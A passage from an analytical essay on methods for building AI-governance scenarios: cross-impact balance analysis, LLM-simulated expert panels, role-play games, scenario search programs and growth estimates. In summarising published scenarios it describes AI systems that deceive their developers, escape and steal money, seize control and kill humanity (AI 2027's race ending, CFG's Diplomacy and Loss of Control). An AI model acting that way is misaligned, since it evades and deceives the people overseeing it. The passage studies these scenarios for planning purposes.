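The inequality identifies the regimes that would last. Weimer-Jehle uses a procedure called succession to work out what happens to the other 14 combinations. If a factor's current state does not have the highest total, the factor switches to the state that does. These switches change the pushes on other factors, so the planner recalculates the totals and repeats the step until nothing changes or the same combinations start to recur.

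Suppose that the industry-led regime is in place and something disturbs it. If all factors update at once, the four factors develop like this:

| Disturbance | Start | Succession | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accident raises public pressure | 1112 | 1111 | Industry-led regime |
| An accident raises pressure and parliament passes a statute | 1212 | 1111 | Industry-led regime |
| Development spreads out and industry influence weakens | 2121 | 2222 | Law-led regime |
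| Development spreads out, and nothing else changes | 2111 | 1121, 2212, 1121, … | Two-step cycle |

In the second row, parliament repeals the binding law that the accident produced, or weakens it until it hardly binds, because strong industry influence pushes the rules towards voluntary with a score of 2, while high public pressure pushes them towards binding with a score of only 1. Meanwhile, the public calms down. Most respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations' survey expected a serious accident to make governance more coherent, but in this example it could do so only briefly.

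A regime's basin of attraction is the set of starting combinations that lead to it, including the regime itself. Here the industry-led and law-led regimes each have a basin of four combinations. The other eight combinations, in which development and influence are in different states, all end in the cycle between 1121 and 2212.

That cycle is an artifact of updating all the factors at once. In 2111, the companies are influential although development has spread out. Their influence makes the industry concentrated again, while in the same step the spread of development makes them lose influence. Each later step reverses both changes, so the cycle never ends. If only one factor changes at a time, the cycle disappears. If influence changes first, the law-led regime follows. If development changes first, perhaps because the leading companies buy up the newcomers, the industry-led regime returns.

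Schweizer and colleagues found the same kind of artefact in a real application. They used experts' scores for population, income and education, each of which could be low, medium or high, and traced all 27 combinations under several succession rules. The table compares updating everything at once with updating only one factor at a time, in an order that puts the fastest factors first:

| Population, income, education | Basin, all at once | Basin, one at a time |
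|---|---|---|
| Low, high, high | 15 | 17 |
| High, medium, medium | 3 | 4 |
| High, low, low | 1 | 6 |
| Cycle between two inconsistent combinations | 8 | None |

The third row is a demographic trap, in which large families, poverty and poor schooling keep each other going. Under the first rule, its basin contains only the trap itself, so any disturbance would end it. Under the second rule, five other combinations lead back to it. Because basin size depends on the rule used, it is an unreliable measure of entrenchment. It also counts all combinations equally, even though some could result from a brief disruption and others would require a change as large as the break-up of an industry.

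The consistent scenarios are safer to rely on because they do not depend on the succession rule. Weimer-Jehle describes four rules that all lead to the same consistent scenarios. Planners can update every factor at once, move each by only one state per step, change only the most inconsistent factor, or follow a fixed order from fast to slow. Zhao (2023), in *An approach to extend Cross-Impact Balance method in multiple timespans*, interprets these rules as styles of policy, from a radical government that tries to fix everything at once to one that works through a list. This interpretation is helpful, but in a governance regime, companies and voters also move the factors, and no government can choose the order in which they change.

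### How much depends on the scores

The two regimes follow from the scores, and the calculation adds no evidence that either of them would last in the real world. Changing a score or two shows what the results depend on:

| Change to the invented scores | Consistent scenarios | What follows an accident in the industry-led regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1111 and 2222 | Pressure fades and no statute appears |
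| High public pressure promotes binding rules with 3, not 1 | 1111 and 2222 | A statute appears and is soon gone |
| Binding rules concentrate development instead of spreading it out | 1111 and 2222 | Pressure fades and no statute appears |
| Voluntary rules raise public pressure with 3, not 1 | 1112 and 2221 | Pressure stays high but no statute appears |
| The first and third of these changes together | None | Parliament passes and repeals statutes again and again |

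In the second row, public pressure now outweighs industry influence, so the accident produces a statute (1211), but the pressure fades in the same step. In the next step, strong industry influence and a quiet public both push towards voluntary rules, and the regime returns to 1111. If people calm down before parliament acts, there is no statute.

A fair objection to the original scores is that binding safety tests can keep small competitors out of the market, which would concentrate development. The third row therefore reverses the relevant score. Experts may disagree about which score is right, but the same regimes last either way because industry influence affects development more strongly than the rules do.

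The disagreement about how the public reacts to voluntary rules affects which regime sustains itself. If voluntary rules raise public pressure with a score of 3, the quiet industry-led regime no longer sustains itself, and a regime with equally powerful companies and permanently angry citizens replaces it. With both changes, no scenario is consistent, and rules alternate between voluntary and binding while the companies keep their influence. Unlike the cycle in the corridor, this one persists even if only one factor changes at a time, because the public wants a law when there is none and loses interest once there is one.

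The law-led regime also appears because of how the scores were set. Every score changes sign when the state reverses, so each push towards one side is matched by an equally strong push towards the other. Weimer-Jehle proves that in any such matrix, reversing every state of a consistent scenario gives another consistent scenario. If 1111 passes the test, 2222 must therefore pass by the same margin.

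Real factors are seldom so symmetrical. Suppose a trade association represents a spread-out industry well enough that the industry keeps its influence, so that push of 2 becomes 0. The law-led regime is still consistent, but the margin for weak influence falls from 6 to 2. If all factors update at once, spreading out development and weakening the companies' influence no longer leads to the law-led regime unless binding rules take effect at the same time.

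The method is designed so that some disagreements between experts don't affect the results. Weimer-Jehle shows that multiplying the scores for all influences on a factor by the same positive number leaves the scenarios unchanged. If two panels differ only in that one scores every influence on public pressure twice as high, both will get the same scenarios. The results depend on how the scores for influences on the same factor compare.

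### From yes or no to degrees

A strict test does not distinguish a regime with a margin of 2 from one with a margin of 20. Schweizer and colleagues therefore added chance to succession. In their local rules, any single factor may change to any other state, and the probability of a change is proportional to *f*(βΔ), where Δ is the new state's total minus the present state's and *f* is an increasing function such as *e*<sup>*x*</sup>. β expresses how closely events follow the experts' scores. Remaining in the present state counts as a change with Δ = 0.

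With *f*(*x*) = *e*<sup>*x*</sup> and β = 1, the industry-led regime in the original example stays as it is in 88% of steps, and public pressure rises in 12%. Each of the other three changes has a probability of 0.2%. Once pressure is high, the next step brings binding rules with a probability of 1.6% and a return to calm with a probability of 87%, so an accident gives reformers only a small chance.

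These figures are invented, like the scores behind them, and a step does not correspond to any number of years. Schweizer and colleagues warn against quoting such probabilities even when the scores come from real experts. Their own results changed with the choice of *f*. The demographic trap was very hard to leave with two of their functions, but it was hardly a trap with a third, which penalises unlikely changes less.

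Ross (2026), in *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes*, uses a separate type of simulation run for each reason why futures can differ. A country may suffer a one-off shock, it may work differently from what the experts assumed, or the experts may be unsure of their scores. Studies often combine all of these into a single range of outcomes. Ross also runs a baseline that has only random disturbances.

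The demonstration concerns decarbonisation and has 15 factors with three states each. It follows them in five-year periods from 2025 to 2050, with 500 runs of each type. In the runs with uncertain scores, the computer draws each score at random from a range around the experts' estimate. Of these runs, 14 ended in high emissions, compared with none or almost none in the other types. A planner who used only the experts' estimates would probably have missed this outcome.

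The 2.8% is not an estimate of the risk of high emissions. Ross steadily widens the spread of the random draws until it is six times as large in 2050 as in 2025, and adds other random shocks. More moderate assumptions might have produced fewer high-emissions endings. Ross calls many of the settings conventional or illustrative and did not run a full sensitivity analysis.

For regimes under stress, Ross also measures how far a simulated world is from a consistent scenario. If μ(*t*) is the consistency margin in period *t*, the burden of a pathway is Σ<sub>*t*</sub> max(0, −μ(*t*)), which adds up only the shortfalls. In the runs with a strong shock in 2030, the factors were out of balance in 43% of periods on average, and the mean burden was 16.5. These figures are partly a result of the model's set-up, which allows at most seven single changes per period across 15 factors, so many periods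 end before the factors have settled. Ross chose this limit because most periods would otherwise have ended in the same scenario. Institutions do adjust slowly, but nobody has measured whether a limit of seven changes in five years is realistic.

We can apply the same idea to the four-factor example by treating each of the eight non-zero scores as the mean of a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and drawing new scores many times. The industry-led regime fails the test in about 28% of draws, mostly because public pressure does not stay low. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it fails in about 8%. A panel that wanted to know whether this regime would last should therefore spend most of its time on the influences on public pressure.

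Ross acknowledges that simulations of this kind are "structured expert judgement stepped through time". Ross adds that parts of the CIB literature have used them to appraise policies, although the underlying judgements cannot support that use.

### Panels simulated by a language model

Scoring takes a lot of work. With *n* factors of *k* states each, experts must fill in *n*(*n* − 1) × *k*² scores, because each pair of factors needs one set of scores for each direction of influence. For 15 factors with three states each, that makes 1,890 scores. Combining the five British scenarios with three governance factors would require 144 scores, twice the 72 judgements needed for a morphological analysis.

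In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to do this work for Germany's energy transition. The model simulated all five experts on a panel, covering subjects from grid infrastructure to public acceptance. The experts were instructed to state their positions, criticise each other and not agree too quickly, but they had to reach one result for every item. The panel chose the factors and states as well as the scores. It also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5, which the program converted to a standard deviation from 1.5 down to 0.2. A second simulated panel, of ten stakeholders such as industry and civil society, later picked a preferred pathway.

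Ross and Ross expect such a panel to produce a new set of scenarios in days instead of months. The workshop transcripts total more than 250,000 words, so a critic can look up the argument behind a particular score. Few human workshops leave such a record. An organisation that can't afford a human workshop could also run the procedure several times with different panels and see which results recur.

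The demonstration shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but not that the scores are good. Agreement among five human experts carries some weight because they have had different careers and read different things. Five characters played by one model share the same training, so they may make the same mistakes and produce convincing arguments for them. The same model also produces the confidence ratings. If it gives a wrong score a high confidence rating, the random draws will stay close to the wrong value and the results will look robust. Ross and Ross mention using several models as an alternative, which would help to the extent that their training differed.

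In AI governance, using a model also creates a conflict of interest, because a model from a leading AI company would be scoring how much influence such companies have over the rules. A sensible compromise would be to have a model draft the scores and reasons, and have people with opposing interests check the ones the result depends on. Ross and Ross's procedure allows this, since a human expert can step in at any stage.

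### What other fields have learned

Schweizer and colleagues count more than 100 studies that have applied CIB. The ones described here concern energy, climate and population, not AI governance, so evidence on how well the method works has to come from other subjects. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* is perhaps the nearest in scale to AI governance, since it treats whole global systems as factors and looks for their possible stable futures.

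In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) reviewed the reported strengths and weaknesses of cross-impact balance analysis (CIB). The few studies that compared CIB with scenarios from group discussion suggest that it regularly finds futures the groups had overlooked. One of these studies, *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, tested CIB on a published set of scenarios because critics doubted that the usual way of writing scenarios could ensure consistency. CIB also requires experts to write down what they believe about each influence, which lets others challenge it. Because the inventor of CIB is the first author of the review, its list of weaknesses is perhaps more persuasive than its list of strengths.

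One of those weaknesses is that the formal procedure can hide the opinions behind it. Eric Kemp-Benedict, whom Weimer-Jehle and colleagues quote, warned that the worldviews of the people who fill in the table influence the results, and that with CIB this could go unnoticed. A consensus score may also reflect only a majority vote or the opinion of the most senior person in the room. Where experts' worldviews differ, those who share one can fill in a separate table. On AI, a group that trusts companies to regulate themselves and a group that doesn't might still find some of the same regimes consistent, and these would deserve particular attention.

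The work involved also limits most studies to between 10 and 20 factors, so planners have to describe the world in broad terms. "Binding rules", for example, covers both a well-funded inspectorate and a law that nobody enforces, though the two would affect industry influence differently.

CIB also adds up influences one pair at a time, but some influences only work in combination. For example, an accident may lead to a law only if public pressure is high and an election is near. Weimer-Jehle proves that CIB can represent any system with a finite number of states, including this one, but it may need extra factors, such as "angry voters before an election". Someone still has to think of the combination first, and leaving influences out is the easiest mistake to make in a table where most scores are zero.

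The consistency rule excludes inconsistent combinations, which may last only a year, but a year of powerful AI under collapsing rules could be long enough for a catastrophe. Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2022), in *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, argue that cross-impact methods without probabilities are unsuitable when risk must not be underestimated. They propose calculating upper and lower bounds on the risk instead, using a nuclear waste repository as their example. Planners should therefore use CIB to look for regimes that would last and assess short-lived dangers separately.

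Scores also go out of date. Public pressure might have little effect on AI rules today and much more after large job losses. Zhao suggests drawing up a separate table for each period and linking the scenarios with the largest basins into a chain. Zhao admits that with symmetrical scores, the best and worst scenarios have equally large basins, so the chain could jump from one to the other for no reason. The four-factor example would have this problem. Separate tables are still a good idea if planners use them to check whether a regime that sustains itself in 2028 would still do so under 2035 conditions.

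### Testing a regime that people want

Planners who discard every inconsistent combination may also discard a future worth working for. Weimer-Jehle and colleagues recommend letting people describe the future they want without regard to consistency, then using the scores to find the obstacles to it.

Suppose a government wants concentrated development under binding rules, with weak industry influence and an alert public. This is 1222 in the original example, and it resembles Regulated Bipolarity. This combination would not sustain itself, because development tends to spread out (a margin of −6) and industry influence tends to recover (a margin of −2). The binding rules are well supported, so a campaign to strengthen them would address the wrong problem.

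Two additions to the example would make the combination consistent. Very expensive computing power could push development towards concentration with a score of 3, which is just enough for a tie. An independent inspectorate with its own experts could push industry influence towards weak with a score of 2. The industry-led regime would also remain consistent, though the margin for strong influence would fall from 6 to 2. The inspectorate could therefore help preserve the regime the government wants, but creating it would not be enough to bring that regime about.

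## Telling the path to a regime through stories and role play

Cross-impact balance can identify regimes that would last, but it gives only a rough idea of how a country might end up in one. Countries can reach the same regime by several routes, and the route can affect how hard the regime is to change later. Suppose two towns have similar one-way systems. One town introduced its system after a year of public meetings, and the shops and bus companies have since planned around it. The other put up temporary signs when a bridge closed. Only the second town could easily go back to two-way traffic.

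In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG, not to be confused with the American CFR) published five scenarios that contain an AI version of this. In three of them, governments restrict open-weight models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation. CFG's *The future of AI* describes a different route each time:

| Scenario | What leads to the restriction | When governments could still have chosen differently |
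|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Researchers break the safeguards of an open model, and hackers use the unrestricted versions for a wave of attacks | Before the release, because nobody can recall the files |
| Big AI | Deepfakes of the US president, and lobbying by the leading AI companies | Before customers came to depend on the companies that lobbied |
| Diplomacy | An AI system escapes and steals about $140,000, and a developer later warns that it cannot make its newest model safe | At any time, though each government fears that the other would pull ahead |

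These restrictions would look almost identical in a description of the end state. But a government that regretted them would face copies already in circulation in Plateau, resistance from powerful companies in Big AI, and a suspicious rival in Diplomacy.

### A gap with three decision points

A branching narrative follows one situation through several decisions and shows where each option leads. All figures in the following example are invented.

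In a small country, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) have begun to make bookings, buy things and sign contracts for people. The governance gap is that no law sets out how a shop can find out whose agent it is dealing with. The largest supplier of agents runs a private register of its customers' agents and offers to open it to everyone.

| Decision | Option that keeps the way back open | Option that narrows it | Cost of replacing the register after the narrower option |
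|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: fraud by unidentified agents | Write an open standard, which takes 18 months | Accept the company's register for now | $20 million in year 3 |
| Year 3: banks want to connect | Require records that users can transfer to another register | Leave the register as it is | $900 million in year 6 |
| Year 6: the company doubles its fees | Move everybody to a public register | License the company and supervise its fees | $2 billion in year 10 |

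If the ministry can spend $100 million without asking parliament for more, reversal becomes costly after the decision in year 3. That decision would probably attract the least attention of the three, because the register is working well by then and the question seems to be about file formats. In year 1 fraud is in the news, and in year 6 people are angry about fees.

With transferable records, replacing the register in year 6 would cost only $60 million. Parliament might still choose to license the company, and the regime would then be formally the same as without transferable records. But parliament could credibly threaten to leave, and the company might withdraw the fee increase before anybody had to act.

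### Five scenarios and ten endings

CFG built its stories from a morphological analysis. It listed 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the US, the EU, China and others sign a binding safety agreement. Each of the nine either happens or doesn't, giving 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, sorted the rest into about ten groups and wrote a year-by-year story for each group. Stories that began alike shared text until an event made them diverge.

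Some of the removals were editorial decisions. CFG considered futures in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse plausible, but left them out because misuse seemed more relevant to policy. This exclusion alone could remove up to 128 of the 512 combinations, and a government deciding whether to restrict open models would want to see some of them.

A group of 20 experts, chosen from outside the AI industry, then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, and it added a second ending after hearing that rivals might hold back. It assigned no likelihoods. The published set has two endings for each scenario:

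| Scenario | Endings | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether a last, enormous training run disappoints or succeeds. If it succeeds, governments choose not to restrict a similar open model. |
| Big AI | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | Whether the US restricts open models at home or also tries to stop other countries from training them. Europe responds with open models of its own or with a crackdown on American companies. |
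| Diplomacy | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Whether researchers learn to detect deception by AI. If they do, countries sign a licensing treaty. If not, the US and China relax their pause to keep up with each other. |
| Arms Race | Hot War; Multipolar World | Whether China invades Taiwan or blockades it, and whether the US then makes concessions. |
| Take-off | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | Whether the AI systems that run most organisations really share people's goals. |

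Government decisions separate the endings only in Big AI and Arms Race. In the other three scenarios, the endings split because the technology develops differently, and governments then react. A minister can learn from these three what to prepare for, but has to look earlier in the story for a decision that might have changed the outcome. In Take-off, for example, people mostly just approve AI recommendations by the time the endings split. Two years earlier, US officials had ignored a rival company that urged the government to slow development.

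Reversal can therefore become hard before a story forks. In Big AI, the fork comes in early 2027, but switching costs have already risen during 2026. A reader who studied only the fork would conclude that Europe's mistake was to confront the American companies, when its position had already weakened the year before.

The stories are most useful when they show developments that a list of end states would leave out, such as a regime growing out of improvisation. In Multipolar World, neutral inspectors move into American and Chinese data centres to monitor a truce, and each new crisis gives them more authority. The EU, which leads the monitoring, then argues that it needs its own advanced AI to understand what it is inspecting. The US and China agree, on condition that they oversee the European supply chain. The result is a balance between three powers that nobody set out to create. In Unstable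 Pause, a ban on releasing powerful models keeps them away from terrorists, but also from the outside researchers who were trying to make them safe.

In the Plateau scenario, AI progress stalls in late 2026, which did not happen. The scenario's path from the open release of a powerful model to a belated ban could still occur in a world of rapid progress.

### A forecast with one fork

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, tells a single story with one fork. They call it their best guess, so it is a forecast in the form of a scenario. They based it on trends, war games and expert feedback. Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, had written a similar piece in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* compares that earlier piece to "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years.

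In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In autumn 2027, its staff find evidence that their most capable AI system is deceiving them, and a small committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes to carry on because China is close behind. The system designs a successor that serves the AI's own goals, AI systems gain control of the economy and the armed forces, and in 2030 they kill humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes to shut the system down, brings in outside researchers and builds successors whose reasoning people can read. Humans survive and stay in charge, but the committee controls a superintelligence, which gives its few members enormous power and leaves most people without much say.

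The authors had included many exact predictions so that they could check them later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared them with events. The results included these:

| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
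| A leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the measurable predictions came true at about 65% of the expected pace. This figure is an average by subject, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power; a plain average gives 75%. The story places the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the pace, the leap would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

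The authors' expectations have moved both ways. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had always expected slower progress, notes that the authors moved towards its view during 2025 and then returned to their previous view. In August the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, added company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers to its forecasting model.

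Such shifts matter for governance even if the order of events stays the same. Major laws take years to pass, so one extra year could determine whether a law or an improvised committee governs the most capable systems.

Most of the grades concern the technology and have little bearing on the fork. The grade for the company's lead is an exception, because a committee can pause without being overtaken only while its rivals are well behind. In the slowdown ending, the US government gains time by giving the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain. If the leading companies are less than two months apart, a pause at one of them would achieve little without such a transfer, which would concentrate power further.

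In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of. A plan should not be tested like a forecast, by whether events match it, because people may decline to follow it.

### Four teams around a table

In a role play, several people decide what governments and companies do and try to outwit each other, whereas in a written story the writers make all those decisions themselves. Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, grew out of an unstructured exercise that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge first tried in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

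The players form four teams, two representing states, such as the US and China, and two representing large technology companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of, and divides its research effort among branches of a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries depend on which. All the teams commit to their choices before learning what the others chose. The facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together, taking into account each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

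In a hypothetical turn, the American team might offer inspections of data centres and tighten its limits on chip exports, while the Chinese team accepts an earlier offer of inspections and uses its other action to steal a company's model. The teams move at the same time, so neither can wait to see whether the other keeps its word. Each team has only two actions, so one that uses both on its rival leaves every other governance gap open for another turn, much as a busy cabinet would.

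Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races destabilised the games and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Agreements between countries came up repeatedly, as did challenges to their robustness. Cybersecurity was critical, company and national interests were hard to align, and an unexpected crisis could dramatically change the course of a game.

These lessons come from a structured elicitation of the game's three senior facilitators. Facilitators also decide what happens when teams' moves conflict, and the game is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. Races may therefore end badly more often if the facilitators expect them to. The designers draw the technology tree in advance, so the games are weak evidence about how quickly AI will advance. They are better evidence about how intelligent people behave when they are in a hurry and distrust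 each other.

Role play can also reveal moves that a single author would miss. Before year 3, the ministry in the register example could ask outsiders to play the company. It might find that the company would accept transferable records in return for official recognition, an option missing from the table above.

### Letting a computer look for the route

A game takes an afternoon to follow one path, whereas a computer can search a very large number of them. Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, needs a starting situation, a list of possible events with their conditions and effects, each actor's aims, and the facts that distinguish one future from another. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then searches the permitted sequences of events and returns one story for each outcome it can reach.

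The program applies some rules of good storytelling. An actor's move must serve the actor's aims, respond to a move against the actor, or prepare for a later move that does either. An event that nobody causes, such as an accident, must lead to a move by an actor. The program doesn't rank the stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage.

The published tests concern wars and shipping, not AI. For the war test, Abdelwahed and colleagues chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs, and defined 65 types of event. Any pair may be at war or at peace, so there are 2<sup>15</sup> = 32,768 conceivable outcomes. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and with a budget of five events, the program found eight outcomes, with wars between five of the pairs:

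| Pair at war in at least one story | War by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes |
| Iran and Israel | Yes |
| Iran and the United States | Yes |
| Iran and Ukraine | No |
| Russia and the United States | No |

None of the other ten pairs fought. Five pairs picked at random would include all three real wars with a probability of (5 × 4 × 3)/(15 × 14 × 13), or 2.2%. But a well-informed person in 2021 would not have picked at random, and the researchers had the benefit of hindsight. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

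The stories were less accurate than the outcomes they reached. In the program's story of how Russia and Ukraine came to war, Ukraine asks Iran for support against Russia, but in reality Iran supplied Russia with drones. In the shipping test, the program correctly included a diversion of ships from the Panama Canal but gave the cause as a blockage instead of a drought. Finding the moment when a regime could still have been changed requires the correct sequence of events, so this weakness matters more for governance than it would seem from the list of wars.

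The program also misses outcomes when it is allowed too few events. The wars between Russia and Ukraine and between Iran and the United States were both under way in June 2025, but the program needs seven events to reach that combination. With a limit of five, it also missed the factory stoppages that followed the diversion of ships from the Red Sea. An outcome missing from the results may just need more events than the limit allowed.

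To use Polyscene on AI governance, an analyst would have to write the list of events. For wars, the list came from an established classification of news reports. For shipping, the researchers assembled 17 types of event from several sources and decided on the conditions themselves, and an analyst of AI governance would probably have to do the same. The stories can't include an event that the analyst forgets to list. The Panama model, for instance, had no railway, although a shipping company moved cargo across the country by rail.

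The analyst would also have to change a basic setting, because Polyscene keeps only one story per outcome and a planner interested in entrenchment wants to see every route to the same regime. The underlying search can list them all, but many of the stories will differ only in the order of unrelated events. The planner could also find the shortest route to an unwelcome regime by raising the budget one event at a time. A regime two events away deserves attention sooner than one nine events away, provided the events are of roughly similar size.

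### Detail that persuades without proving anything

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before. The whole story has a probability of 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Experiments on judgement have found that many readers feel added detail makes a story more likely.

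The $140,000 that the escaped AI system steals in Diplomacy is memorable but invented, and the argument would be the same without it. Charts can also mislead. CFG projected the growth of training runs using starting yearly factors of 2.5 for Plateau and 3.5 for Take-off, which it chose to match the stories. The resulting curves help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence that either is right.

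*Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), by one of the designers of Intelligence Rising, explains why fiction is a poor guide to AI. Authors need to entertain, and hardly anyone holds them to account for a misleading picture, so attention concentrates on utopia and catastrophe. Scenario writers also want readers, and may overlook less dramatic cases, such as a private register of AI agents that slowly becomes impossible to replace. Yet such a regime could be more typical of how governance becomes entrenched than either ending of *AI 2027*.

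Exact details are valuable because they can turn out to be wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo could grade their story only because it contained dates and numbers, and few scenario writers have held themselves to account so openly. But the details they could check are mostly about products, revenue and test scores, while the ones that frighten readers concern a committee and a deceptive machine. FutureSearch found the story far-fetched in 2025, but a year later it found many of the predictions "scarily close". The success of the early predictions is a good reason to take their view of the technology more seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe the story's account of the committee.

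Agreement between vivid stories can also mislead. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among the experts who commented on CFG's drafts, so the appearance of self-improving AI in both their stories and CFG's does not represent two independent opinions.

Planners can protect themselves by deleting every detail that no decision depends on. In the register example, the fraud in year 1 could just as well be a tax scandal, and the fees could triple instead of doubling. But if planners delete the question of whether records can be transferred, the story no longer explains why going back became so expensive.

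## What each regime would mean for power and welfare

A pathway shows how a country could arrive at a regime, but people also have to decide whether they would want to live under it for decades. Tenants judging a block of flats would look at the roof and the rent. They might also ask who may knock down a wall, who can stop them, where a neighbour can complain, and how to dismiss the managing agent, since even a sound roof will eventually need repairs and the agent may stop making them.

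### Four questions about power, five about welfare

For AI, the questions about power are who can build the most capable systems, who can forbid others to build or use them, who can appeal a decision, and who can replace the people who make the rules. The last two matter more the longer a regime lasts, because even good rule-makers eventually make mistakes.

Few countries can build advanced AI now. According to Segal, the United States had about 75% of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. In the United States, companies build most of the AI. Private investment in AI there exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

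A company's ability to build AI can also weaken a government's ability to restrict it. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, apparently to punish it, while American forces were using its model Claude in operations in Iran. The government was therefore retaliating against a supplier it still relied on. Weaker states have fewer ways to retaliate. Segal warns that a company could cut them off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over tax or content moderation.

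Legal authority is only one kind of power. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) distinguishes economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power, and examines how each flows between people, states, companies and advanced AI systems. Epistemic power, roughly control over what others can know, is easy to overlook. A regulator may have the legal authority to forbid a model but still approve it because only the developer understands the tests. The paper treats some AI systems as actors because of their effects on society, without claiming that they are persons. This helps trace influence, but a company could use the same language to shift blame to its product.

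The measures of welfare are total income, its distribution, safety, freedom and the ability to correct mistakes. Correcting a mistake takes more than replacing whoever made it. For example, a new government can repeal the rule that allowed the release of a dangerous open model, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded.

Planners need to distinguish at least two levels of safety risk. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows an eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. They class a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential, along with extinction. Planners who count only deaths would miss the harm of such a regime.

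### Estimates of growth

Total income is the easiest of the five to quantify, but estimates differ enormously. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects several. Goldman Sachs expected widespread adoption to raise annual world output by 7% over ten years, while Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) get 18% a year from a model of an economy in which machines can do all work.

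Economists as a group expect much less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. If that happened, they would expect American growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, up from 2.4% in 2025, according to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They would also expect the richest 10% to hold 80% of wealth, the most since 1939.

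As an illustration, the table compounds each rate for 25 years, about as long as an entrenched regime might last:

| Estimate | Annual growth | Income after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical trend, world | 2.07% | 1.7 |
| Goldman Sachs, world | Trend, plus 7% in total | 1.8 |
| Economists, US, if AI advances very fast | 3.5% | 2.4 |
| Korinek and Suh, after full automation | 18% | 63 |
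| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 706 |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest. Better forecasts of the technology would do little to narrow that range, because only 5.2% of the variance in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement about how capable AI will be, according to Marginal Revolution. Most of the experts would still disagree if they knew exactly what AI could do, because they disagree about how it would affect the economy. Rules probably account for part of this disagreement, since they affect how fast firms adopt AI and who may own it.

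### Output can rise while wages fall

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks. People can do every task, and machines can do those below a level of complexity that rises over time. While labour is scarce compared with capital, a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital. This advantage disappears once machines can do a share of tasks equal to *K*/(*K* + *L*), where *K* is the number of units of capital and *L* the number of units of labour.

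In their simulations, *K* starts at 4.6, *L* is 1, and machines can already do 61% of tasks. If nobody added capital, workers would lose their advantage once machines could do 4.6/5.6, or 82%, of tasks, when almost a fifth still needed a person. Solving the equations with these values shows that output would by then be 31% higher, but the wage would be 64% lower and labour's share of income would have fallen from 66% to 18%.

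In practice people do invest, and more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on a race between automation and investment, which Korinek and Suh simulate in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows by about 2% a year | Rise roughly in step with output |
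| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything after 20 years | Eventually grows by 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
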